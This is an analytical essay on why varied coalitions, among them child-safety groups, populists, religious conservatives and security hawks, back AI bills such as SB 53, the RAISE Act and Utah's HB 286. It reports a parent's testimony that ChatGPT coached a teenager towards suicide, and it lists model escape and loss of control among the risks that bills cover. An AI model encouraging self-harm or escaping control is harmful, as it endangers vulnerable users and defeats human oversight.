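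Working in a coalition may achieve little by itself. In *Power to the Partners* (2025), a book based on more than 1,700 coalitions, Dwidar lists four studies from 1993 to 2006 that found no relationship, or a negative one, between building coalitions and getting results. Five later studies found a positive one. Dwidar's dissertation, *Power to the partner*, found that working in coalitions did not significantly increase the influence of organisations representing minorities, but having more elite partners did. A later article, *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, found that a coalition's variety and money predicted influence, while coalition work alone did not.

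### Winnable bills attract allies

Many organisations prefer to support bills that have a chance of passing, so a varied coalition may result from a bill's good prospects. Lorenz tried to limit this problem by controlling for the total number of groups lobbying on each bill. Lorenz also argued that the problem could explain the result only if bills attracted new kinds of supporters, and not just more lobbying, as they advanced. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't address differences in the bills' content.

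Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz estimated the political position of 1,007 bills in Congress and found that moderate proposals advanced further than partisan ones. A bill's moderation could both attract varied supporters and win votes, without either causing the other. SB 53 may be an example. It was much narrower than SB 1047, and that could explain both the milder opposition to it and Newsom's decision to sign it.

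Selection can also make mixed alliances look weaker than they are. In *Lobbying makes strange bedfellows*, Beyers and De Bruycker (2018) studied 72 European Commission policies and interviewed representatives of interest groups. Coalitions of business and non-business groups usually formed on issues that drew a lot of public and media attention. If those issues are harder to win, comparing success rates alone will understate what mixed coalitions achieve.

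Influence is hard to measure even without these problems. A group can be on the winning side without changing anyone's mind, or be on the losing side but may still have removed the clause it disliked most. Kim and colleagues' comparison of MapLight with lobbying reports showed that public positions are also a poor record of effort. The best evidence of influence on an AI bill would be a dated amendment, the letter in which a group requested it, and testimony from the people who agreed to it. Counts of supporters can at most suggest where to look for such evidence.

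### What an endorsement tells a legislator

Legislators and their staff have little time for most bills, so they need shortcuts. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) proposes that congressional staff rely more on whether a coalition seems credible than on what it claims. A group's endorsement is informative if the group is more likely to endorse a good bill than a bad one. "Good" here might mean that the bill would help constituents or that it could pass.

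Suppose a group endorses 60% of good bills and 30% of bad ones. Its endorsement doubles the odds that a bill is good, so a legislator who starts at even odds, or a probability of 0.50, would move to odds of 2 to 1, or about 0.67.

| What the legislator sees | Odds that the bill is good | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No endorsements yet | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| One endorsement | 2 to 1 | 0.67 |
| A second, independent endorsement | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
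| A second endorser that copies the first half the time | About 2.5 to 1 | 0.71 |
| A second endorser that always copies the first | 2 to 1 | 0.67 |

The fourth row applies if the second group judges the bill for itself in the other half of cases. Even then, its endorsement adds much less than an independent group's would. A hundred organisations that always follow the first group would leave the legislator's estimate at 0.67.

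Variety matters in this argument because groups from different fields are less likely to copy one another. If one organiser gathered most of the companies that backed SB 1047, their endorsements may have been little more informative than a single one. A children's group and a union are more likely to have reached their own conclusions about SB 53. They could still have relied on the same briefing from the bill's sponsors, and a legislator would then learn less from their support than it seems.

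An endorsement is also stronger evidence when it comes from a group that rarely gives one. If a business association endorsed 10% of good safety bills and 1% of bad ones, its support would multiply the odds that a bill is good by ten, raising the legislator's estimate from 0.50 to 0.91. Support from a safety organisation that endorsed every safety bill would leave the estimate unchanged. This is the best argument for recruiting unusual allies, although a legislator has to know a group's record of endorsements to draw the inference.

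### Access, resources and political cover

Different groups can also reach different legislators. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz argues that a varied coalition has connections to interests in many districts, and that committee chairs treat this as an early sign that a bill can survive later stages. In Sacramento, a legislator with no interest in AI may still meet with SEIU. If access matters most, though, a coalition should recruit groups that undecided legislators listen to, even if that makes its membership look less varied.

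Partners can also pool resources, which Phinney sees as one of the main uses of coalitions for groups representing poor people. *Power to the Partners* cites earlier survey figures showing that about a quarter of social and economic justice organisations employed lobbyists, compared with 54% of mainstream interest groups. AI safety organisations mostly lack members, which unions can supply. However, strong groups join coalitions too, and *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants* (Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano, 2025), a review of 80 articles, found only mixed support for the idea that coalitions are used mainly by weak groups.

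Heaney and Leifeld argue in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that groups may contribute more to a coalition if they see its bipartisanship as a sign that it will win. A mixed coalition could also look effective, then, partly because its members work harder for causes they already expect to succeed.

An alliance can also protect legislators from attack by their own side. In 2017, a Republican health bill would have replaced much of the Affordable Care Act. Lorenz suggests that the bill's varied opponents protected the senators whose votes defeated it. The tax bill that Republicans passed the same year had more organisations against it than for it, but the opponents represented a narrower range of interests. Lorenz picked these two examples to illustrate the argument, so they are weak evidence for it.

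Such alliances are less unusual than they look, since interest groups don't always divide by party. The Monkey Cage's *Interest Groups and Strange Bedfellows* (2009) describes research by Matt Grossmann and Casey Dominguez, who found that these groups resemble two party camps in elections but not in debates over legislation. A Republican who votes for an AI rule can therefore cite a conservative parents' group to primary voters, and a Democrat can cite a union. Dwidar's finding that bipartisan coalitions had no advantage with federal agencies fits this explanation, since agency officials don't run in primaries.

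### Bootleggers and Baptists

Unlike groups may also want the same rule for different reasons, not all of which they would admit to. The economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern in a 1983 article, "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a justification they could repeat in public, and the bootleggers gave them money or quiet support, without the two groups ever having to meet. *Power to the Partners* describes a modern case that looks similar, in which environmental justice groups and oil industry associations together opposed a change to federal rules on petrol containing 15% ethanol.

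On an AI bill, the bootlegger would be a company that gains because the rules cost its competitors more. Chamber of Progress made roughly this charge when it said that SB 1047 would entrench the largest companies. If so, the largest developers should have welcomed the bill, but OpenAI and trade associations that represent big technology firms opposed it. SB 1047 therefore fits the theory poorly, although companies can misjudge their interests and one developer's opposition doesn't prove that every developer would have lost.

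SB 53 better fits the idea that companies support rules that burden their rivals more. Anthropic supported the bill and already followed many of the practices it required, so the bill would have cost Anthropic less than it would have cost a large competitor that did not follow them. But it gave Anthropic no obvious protection from start-ups, because its main duties applied only to large developers. Anthropic said it wanted to stop competition from eroding safety, and a company with that motive would have supported the bill too, so we can't infer from its support which motive mattered more. A company's support for a rule that cost it more than its rivals would be better evidence of its motives.

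Yandle's theory also predicts that allies will disagree over wording, because Baptists mostly care that a rule exists and works, while bootleggers care about who has to comply. Safety groups with a corporate ally therefore have reason to look closely at thresholds and exemptions, where a company could gain an advantage without undermining the bill's stated purpose.

### How large should a winning coalition be?

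The political scientist William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that winning coalitions tend to be no larger than they need to be. If five legislators are dividing $60 million and three votes are enough, three winners get $20 million each. Admitting a fourth would cut each share to $15 million, so the three have a reason to keep the fourth out. Riker's result assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss and that everyone knows how many votes they have. Members who are unsure of the count may recruit a few extra as insurance.

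The winning coalitions on AI bills have been larger than they needed to be. SB 1047 passed both houses with votes to spare, and the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 against the federal moratorium in 2025. One more legislator voting for a safety rule takes nothing away from the others, as it would if they were dividing a fixed sum of money. It is also unclear what size counts as winning when an executive can veto the bill. SB 1047's coalition was large enough to pass the bill but too small to override a veto.

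Riker's argument applies better to outside groups that want something in return for their support. A union that only signs a letter asks very little of the coalition. If it wants a clause on layoffs, the coalition may lose the votes of legislators close to employers. Lorenz's finding that additional organisations from the same interest didn't help is consistent with Riker, but Lorenz counted lobbying organisations and did not observe any bargaining. Blackburn's draft federal framework is closer to what Riker had in mind, because each of the causes it combines could win one group's support while giving another a reason to oppose the whole bill.

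## Why do child-safety groups support frontier AI bills?

Thirteen children's and youth groups were on the Assembly committee's list of SB 53 supporters, but none had been on its June 2024 list for SB 1047. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and is meant to prevent catastrophes. It has no rule specific to children and does not cover social media, online abuse or teenagers' mental health, the subjects most of these groups had worked on.

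### The letter of 24 September 2025

Twenty-three organisations gave their reasons in a letter to Governor Newsom, which Encode AI (2025) published five days before he signed the bill. They began by arguing that policymakers failed to act when the first social media platforms appeared, and that those platforms went on to damage the lives of a generation. They added that the companies that profit from social media now lead the race to build advanced AI, so lawmakers should not wait again.

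The signatories asked for disclosure first because they thought lawmakers had known too little about social media. They named Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar, two former Facebook employees who went public about harm to teenagers, and argued that both could have come forward years earlier with legal protection. Published safety plans would also have shown what the companies were doing, or refusing to do. In one passage of the letter, the signatories connect frontier models to children more directly, pointing out that companies are building their most advanced systems into services that millions of young people already use.

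Much of the rest was written for Newsom and matches the bill's provisions to the recommendations of the expert report he had commissioned. Any of SB 53's supporters could have signed that part. Developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services in one passage and to the Attorney General in another, perhaps because the drafters reused text about an earlier version of the bill.

The comparison with social media has two weaknesses. First, Meta and Google run large social platforms and develop frontier models, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not grow out of social media. Second, SB 53 would have done little about social media if it had existed fifteen years ago. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so Haugen's evidence about teenagers' mental health would probably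 have fallen outside its whistleblower protections. The comparison is a better argument for learning about risks early than for the risks SB 53 covers.

### Who signed

Encode AI, one of SB 53's sponsors, and Design It For Us, a youth-led group that campaigns about online platforms, headed the letter's list of signatories. Other signatories included Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction, ParentsTogether Action, the Children's Advocacy Institute, the Parents Television and Media Council and Suicide Awareness Voices of Education. Several others, such as the Center for Digital Democracy and The Midas Project, work mainly on privacy or technology. StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill* named three of the signatories, none of them a children's group, so that coverage did not identify the coalition's unusual members.

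Of the 13 children's and youth groups on the Assembly's list, only All Girls Allowed did not sign the letter. This overlap suggests that one organiser, plausibly Encode AI, recruited most of them together. If so, Newsom had less reason to treat their support as 12 independent judgements of the bill.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. On 16 September, Matthew Raine told a Senate subcommittee that ChatGPT had spent months coaching Adam towards suicide (Raine 2025, *Written Testimony*). Two other parents also testified, as did Common Sense Media and the American Psychological Association. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong 2025) describes the hearing as lawmakers' first major one on the safety of AI chatbots. Josh Hawley, a Republican, chaired it, and Dick Durbin was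 the senior Democrat.

The children's groups were already listed as supporters of SB 53 for an Assembly hearing five days before the testimony, so the testimony can't be why they joined the coalition. The lawsuit may have prompted some late letters, but ParentsTogether Action had backed a frontier bill a year before the suit. The case more likely made legislators who were already being asked to regulate AI more receptive to these groups.

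The legal fight widened on 14 October 2026, when eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Many of their claims resemble those that Meta had settled in August, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. State prosecutors were by then applying the social media comparison to a company with a different history. Families' suits were still before a San Francisco court in December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, so OpenAI's liability remained unresolved.

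### The chatbot bills

In 2025 California's Legislature passed two rival bills on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or a romantic partner. Common Sense Media sponsored the stricter one, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of sexually explicit exchanges (California Legislature, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025). Adam Raine's parents were among those who urged Governor Newsom to sign it (Wolffe, *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users*). He vetoed it in October and signed the narrower SB 243. Lima-Strong saw the outcome as largely a victory for technology groups (*Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, 2025).

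The main bills had reached these stages by late 2026:

- SB 243 took effect in California on 1 January 2026. Chatbots must remind children every three hours that they are talking to AI, and companies need a protocol for conversations about self-harm. Injured users have a limited right to sue, according to TechInformed.
- Newsom signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, lists time limits for minors, safety plans and alerts to parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could face liability.
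- New York's S 9051 would ban companion chatbots for under-18s, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. The legislature gave it final passage in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).
- The GUARD Act, Hawley's federal bill, would ban AI companions for minors and create criminal penalties for some harmful chatbot behaviour. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, which left it needing a vote of the full Senate. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* notes that civil liberties and privacy advocates consider its wording too broad.
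- The Kids Online Safety Act, an older federal proposal on social media, won unanimous approval from a Senate committee on 5 August 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, explains that the House had already passed its own package by 267 to 117, without the duty of care that senators consider essential. A duty of care would oblige companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, reported that the two chambers still had to settle their differences.

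Maria Raine held a photograph of her son at the event for California's 2026 laws, the Associated Press reported in *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). Campaigning by bereaved parents probably does not fully explain why SB 1119 was signed, since they had also campaigned for AB 1064, which failed. The 2026 bill had OpenAI's support, and Common Sense Media had by then reached an agreement with the company. Corporate support can come with conditions. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, found technology companies trying to write state chatbot rules that would exempt some of their main products.

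### What the groups want and what they lend

These groups' own priorities are mostly age limits, duties for chatbot companies and liability when a child is harmed. SB 53 includes none of these, so a developer could comply with it fully and still release a companion chatbot for twelve-year-olds.

The child-safety and frontier-safety agendas overlap on testing and disclosure. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told senators that independent safety testing is essential to protecting children, and that companies' terms of service create legal uncertainty for the people who do it (Torney, *Questions for the Record*, 2025). Matthew Raine wrote in his answers to senators that transparency and accountability "must be the rule, not the exception" (Raine, *Questions for the Record*, 2025). A frontier-safety group could have written either answer. But Raine wanted companies to disclose evidence of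 harm to individual children, while SB 53's safety plans deal with catastrophic risks.

In return, frontier bills get supporters whom legislators find hard to dismiss. ParentsTogether Action claims to represent more than 3 million families. Parents can also describe a loss that has already happened, whereas advocates worried about engineered pathogens have to argue from forecasts. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, addressed one of his written questions to Raine "parent to parent".

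In December 2025, more than 150 New York parents, some of them bereaved, urged Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act, a frontier AI bill, in a letter organised by The Tech Oversight Project (2025) and ParentsTogether. They wanted her to sign it without changes, according to a Verge report quoted by The Tech Oversight Project, but she negotiated changes before signing. Neither the letter nor its timing shows whether she would have vetoed the bill without the parents' appeal.

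An earlier coalition letter for the RAISE Act and the SB 53 letter share a sentence in which only the bill's name differs. The sentence describes the bill as providing the "basic protections that we failed to enact" when social media first appeared. Campaigners had evidently found an argument they could reuse in another state without new evidence about frontier models.

Chatbot bills also bring these groups into contact with both parties. Schiff is the lead cosponsor of the SAFE KIDS Act, a chatbot bill that Republican senator John Curtis unveiled in June 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Schiff has also written a frontier bill, so a children's group that already works with his office on chatbots could easily raise frontier models there. However, his interest in both subjects doesn't show that one led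 to the other.

### Distrust, favours or conviction?

Shared distrust of the companies best explains the SB 53 letter. Its signatories argued mainly from the past conduct of technology companies and hardly discussed how an AI system might cause a catastrophe. Distrust also explains why they supported the bill even though it had no rules for children. A group that believes these companies hide what they know has a reason to support almost any disclosure law that covers them.

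The groups may also have exchanged favours. Common Sense Media's *Kids' Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* shows that Encode AI and Tech Oversight California supported that bill before its Senate vote, and Common Sense Media later signed the SB 53 letter with them. A trade would produce this pattern, but Encode AI is youth-led and had its own reasons to support a bill on children and chatbots. An email or interview describing a bargain would be much better evidence than the same names appearing on two lists.

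The best evidence of conviction comes from ParentsTogether Action (2024), which urged Newsom to sign SB 1047 seven months before Adam Raine died, when it had no prominent chatbot case to publicise. In its letter, the group asked for safety testing and for developers to take reasonable precautions against "societal level harm". It later supported SB 53 and helped organise the parents' letter supporting New York's frontier bill. But its 2024 letter relied on warnings from unnamed experts and compared AI with social media, so conviction and distrust were probably hard to separate within the group.

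Other groups' priorities are easier to see from where they put their effort. On the day of the SB 53 letter, Children Now's *Over 380 Organizations Demand Governor Newsom Protect Kids' Mental Health Online* (2025) announced that over 380 organisations had signed a letter for AB 1043, a bill on children's online safety. Two days earlier, nearly 70 organisations were backing AB 1064, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025). These totals are not strictly comparable, since the AB 1043 letter went out through an existing network of children's organisations. But two days after the SB 53 letter, Common Sense Media (2025) held a press conference for AB 1064 and a bill on social media warning labels. Most of the children's groups probably agreed with SB 53 and were willing to sign a letter for it, but would not have put much effort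 into passing it.

A parents' group knows how families feel about technology companies, so its endorsement gives legislators useful evidence of how voters will receive a bill, but much weaker evidence that the bill would prevent a catastrophe.

### Does child safety draw attention away from catastrophic risk?

Someone worried mainly about catastrophe could object that the alliance helps the wrong bills. Legislators have limited time, and chatbot bills appeal to them because the victims are identifiable and the votes are often unanimous. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. A legislator who has voted for one may feel they have dealt with AI, although requiring a chatbot to show a reminder every three hours does nothing to stop the theft of a dangerous model. A company could also support a chatbot law and then cite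 it as a reason to delay frontier rules.

The number of chatbot bills shows that the subject is popular, but not that these bills displaced frontier bills. California enacted a frontier law (SB 53) and a chatbot law (SB 243) within about two weeks of each other. New York's legislature passed its companion-chatbot ban six months after Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the state's frontier law. Both states were unusually willing to regulate technology, though, so they are a weak test of what happens where legislators will accept only one AI bill. A better test would compare politically similar states to see whether those that passed chatbot laws were later less likely to take up frontier bills.

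Children's groups would have campaigned on chatbots even without an alliance. Refusing to work with them would not have returned that attention to catastrophic risk, and SB 53 would have lost about a quarter of its registered supporters. Chatbot laws can also make frontier rules more familiar, since SB 1119, like SB 53, requires safety plans. The objection is stronger when a frontier-safety group uses staff time on chatbot bills. Work on age limits leaves its lobbyists less time for frontier models, so the group needs some reason to expect that its new partners will return the help.

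## Why do populist, religious and security-minded conservatives support AI rules?

Child safety is only one of the reasons conservatives join AI coalitions. Populists object to the power of technology companies and expect AI to destroy jobs. Religious conservatives object to machines that imitate or replace human beings, and to the harm chatbots do to families. Security hawks want to keep advanced chips and models from China and want the government to test dangerous models. Some people hold all these views. Many of these conservatives are loyal supporters of President Trump, whose White House has tried to stop some of the rules they want.

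Republican voters are about as worried about AI as Democrats. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* cites a 2025 Pew poll in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The sharper disagreement is among Republican politicians, donors and activists.

### Populists

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, hosts the *War Room* podcast and has warned its audience for more than a year that AI could devastate employment. During the 2025 fight over the moratorium on state AI laws, he objected to giving "these tech bros" a decade without regulation, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reports that by May 2026 he was asking for "mandatory testing and government approval" of the most powerful models. That would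 go well beyond SB 53, which lets developers release a model without permission.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has put populist demands into bills. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that developers submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme before release. Later that year he and Mark Warner, another Democrat, proposed making large companies report layoffs caused by AI. Hawley also opposed the moratorium early on. A spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told Woolf that Hawley had wanted to "burn this proposal to the ground".

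Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, voted for the House budget bill without knowing that it contained the moratorium on state AI laws. She then wrote that she was "adamantly OPPOSED" to the moratorium and called it a "violation of state rights". States' rights are a good reason to vote against preemption, but someone can defend them without supporting any particular AI rule. Greene could have been satisfied if Congress had left states alone and no state had acted.

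Populists had quarrelled with Silicon Valley before AI became a major issue for them. Woolf describes disputes over visas for skilled foreign workers, which technology companies rely on and much of Trump's base opposes. In October 2026, Humans First, a conservative group, published an "America First AI Policy" that proposed both export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). An AI safety organisation could easily accept the export controls but dislike the visa restrictions, especially if it recruits researchers from abroad.

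### Religious conservatives

Some religious conservatives object to the goal of the technology. Brendan Steinhauser, a conservative campaign strategist who now leads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that evangelicals believe God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them. He thinks the dispute on the right is about "man's place in the cosmos". Joe Allen, a writer who has worked on Bannon's podcast and calls himself a heterodox Christian, said building AI is "among the most blasphemous endeavors" because its developers want to create something greater than the human mind.

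Other church leaders want AI to develop quickly. In May 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez organised a letter to Trump whose signatories wanted the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly", Fox News reported. They told him to win the AI race, but not at any cost, and warned that AI could take jobs in most industries. They asked for an advisory council that would include people of faith and ethicists, according to The Christian Post. This is a much weaker measure than government approval of models. Time's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* notes how flattering the letter was to the president.

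One of its signatories, the pastor Jeff Grenell, had a more everyday concern. He trains other pastors and tells them to let AI outline a sermon but not write the manuscript. Otherwise, he told Woolf, they would be cheating the congregation of what should come from a pastor's own mind and heart.

Harm to families is easier to write into law. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former school counsellor, opposed the moratorium because it would have undone a Texas law protecting children. She told Woolf that "we don't beta-test on our kids", but also that she wanted Texas to keep regulation light. A chatbot law could satisfy Paxton, but neither that nor a law that only required developers to publish safety plans would address Allen's objection to building such systems at all.

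### Security hawks and the chip bills

Security hawks focus on the inputs to advanced AI. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, many of them designed by the American company Nvidia, so export limits can slow Chinese developers. The finished model is stored as weights, the numerical values set during training, and anyone who copies them gets the model without training it.

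Republicans and Democrats have worked together on several bills to restrict exports:

- **The GAIN AI Act:** Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wanted chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included the measure in its defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final version in December.
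- **The Chip Security Act:** Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, introduced this bill in May 2025 to require a way of checking where exported chips are. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led a House version.
- **The AI OVERWATCH Act:** Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed letting Congress block chip sales much as it can block arms sales. His committee approved the bill by 42 to 2 in January 2026, which left it needing votes in the full House and the Senate.

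Mast's bill followed Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Its main opponents were therefore Nvidia and the administration, including David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser. Most Democrats on the committee sided with Mast.

Companies were also divided over the GAIN AI Act. Microsoft and Anthropic supported it, as did the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, while Nvidia lobbied against it. Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists fits this alliance better than it fits SB 1047. Microsoft, a cloud company, would have gained earlier access to scarce chips, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. Senators could defend the bill on national security grounds, and both companies may have believed that argument too.

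Hawks who support export controls may still oppose domestic safety rules. A law that keeps chips from China doesn't require American developers to test their models, and someone who wants the United States to stay ahead may oppose rules at home for that reason. Safety organisations can therefore expect hawks to help with export controls and security against theft, but have to persuade them separately that developers should publish safety plans or get approval before release.

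### The organisations in between

The Alliance for Secure AI is a non-profit that campaigns for a cautious approach to AI. Peyton Hornberger, who runs its communications, told Woolf that people sceptical of AI have "two big buckets" of concerns: immediate harms, such as chatbots that exploit children, and long-term and existential threats. A group that works on both can talk to parents' organisations as well as critics of AI laboratories. Steinhauser, its chief executive, helped organise the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009, so he also knows activists whom AI researchers would be unlikely to meet.

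He used those contacts to help set up Humans First. Transformer traces the group to conversations in 2025 between Allen and two leaders of the Center for AI Safety, Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang. Zhang and a colleague incorporated it in January 2026, and the center gave it a loan. Members of the center had asked Steinhauser who could lead its conservative wing. He recommended Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

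Humans First began as a nonpartisan group, with a conservative wing under Kremer and a progressive one under the organiser Alexander McCoy. It launched publicly in March 2026 and became purely conservative in April, with Kremer as its chair. She told Transformer that activists have to trust the people they work with, and that official ties between the two sides made this harder. Transformer thinks that attacks from the right on the group's links to the center also played a significant part in the change. Allen, who wanted a movement outside both parties, left.

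Unlike some of the researchers he was working with, Allen had never believed that AI would bring collective ruin. He thought their warnings were exaggerated but strong enough to build a movement on. Allies with such different beliefs can work together as long as they only need to agree on a demand such as government testing. They are more likely to disagree over priorities, and by the summer of 2026 Humans First was putting much of its effort into protests against data centres. At one in New Jersey, Transformer's reporter found Democrats, Republicans and people unhappy with both parties, few of whom knew much about Humans First. They wanted to stop a data centre from being built, and it is unclear whether they would also write to a senator about testing frontier models.

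The Alliance for a Better Future, which launched in March 2026, bases its case for AI rules on the family. The Daily Signal reported that its policy council has members from nine organisations, including the Family Policy Alliance, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the American Principles Project. Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative think tank, chairs the council. Fox News listed the Heritage Foundation as a member, an error that The Daily Signal also made and corrected. The alliance's chief executive, Janet Kelly, wants "great AI with American values, not just Silicon Valley values" (Macias, 2026, *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech*). The alliance planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026 on advertising and public education.

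Its agenda is mostly child protection, and its clearest connection to AI safety groups is through the Institute for Family Studies, another member of the policy council. That institute and the Future of Life Institute both support *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The Future of Life Institute has also been recruiting religious allies, and its page *Christianity in the Age of AI* lists pastors, ministers and a retired Church of England vicar.

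### The letter of May 2026

On 15 May 2026, Humans First sent Trump a letter from more than 60 of his supporters. They asked him to sign an executive order requiring "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before release. The signatories compared such models to nuclear materials, which governments control strictly, and to aircraft, which regulators certify. They wrote that the most powerful systems were already able, or would soon be able, to help design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets.

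The wording appealed to different kinds of conservative supporters. Populists would have recognised the attack on "unelected elites" who experiment on the public. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) also quotes the line "we cannot trust these companies to police themselves". The text addressed hawks' concerns about weapons and infrastructure. It also complained that some firms had talked of selling their most capable systems to countries with different values, as The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* describes.

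The signatories were more religious than the text. About three dozen were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. Bannon, Kremer and Steinhauser signed, as did Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. Their support suggests that asking for government approval of AI models is now respectable among Trump's supporters.

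In June Trump signed an order creating a formal government review of advanced models, but companies can choose whether to take part. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* calls this a middle ground. The letter's signatories didn't get the mandatory approval they had asked for. Even officials who favoured testing had backed away from that idea. We can't credit the signatories with the voluntary version either. Axios reported that the White House was already weighing several options when the letter arrived, and companies including Google, Microsoft and xAI had by then agreed to give the government early access to their models.

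### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who used to work at Google, made the clearest attempt to join conservative causes in one frontier AI bill when he introduced HB 286 in January 2026. AI experts and child-safety groups had helped shape the bill, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*.

HB 286, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), combined catastrophic risk and child safety, which California had covered in separate laws. The bill would have applied mainly to developers that had trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and earned at least $500 million a year. It would have required them to publish and follow a public safety plan. Any of them with a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use would also have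 needed a child protection plan.

| | Public safety plan | Child protection plan |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | A single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property | A chatbot behaving towards a minor in a way that, in a human, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress |
| How the harm could arise | Help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons; serious crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight; a model escaping control | Conversations with the chatbot, including ones that lead to self-harm |
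| Duties in both plans | Assess and reduce the risk, use outside assessors, respond to incidents | The same |
| Duties in one plan only | Set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protect model weights, manage risks from using models inside the company | None |

The bill defined a "covered risk" as either a catastrophic risk or a child safety risk, and it would have barred developers from misleading the public about either. Developers would have had 15 days to report a safety incident of either kind to the state's AI office. If a critical incident, such as losing control of a model, put lives in imminent danger, they would have had 24 hours to tell the authorities. Fines would have run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill would also have legally protected employees who reported dangers.

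Fiefia presented the bill by discussing the death of Adam Raine (Cabrera, 2026, *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans*). In a floor speech quoted by Utah Public Radio (2026), he argued that OpenAI had rushed out a new model to beat a competitor and hadn't followed its own safety protocols. This argument connects child safety and weapons risks better than the SB 53 letter's comparison with social media does. If competition makes a company skip its own tests, the untested model could harm a child or help someone build a weapon, and a duty to follow a published plan would address both risks.

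A House committee approved the bill 8–0 on 27 January, with two members not voting, according to the Utah House of Representatives (2026). On the House floor, the Republican majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" it, or set it aside without a vote. On 12 February the White House sent Utah's leaders a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and calling it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda".

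The White House called Fiefia's Utah AI bill "unfixable" and named no amendments it wanted, which left him nothing to negotiate. Opponents usually name the changes they want, as the California Chamber of Commerce did on SB 53. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* reports that officials had also spent weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill.

The memo angered conservatives who thought the White House had promised to spare state child-safety laws. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had exceptions for child safety, and Institute for Family Studies' *The White House is wrong* (2026) describes these as a compromise with his own voters that the White House then broke. Nine parents, most or all of whom blamed AI-driven platforms for harm to their children, asked Utah's leaders to reconsider the bill. On 3 March, more than 50 Republican legislators from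 22 states asked Trump in a letter to ease the pressure on states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026).

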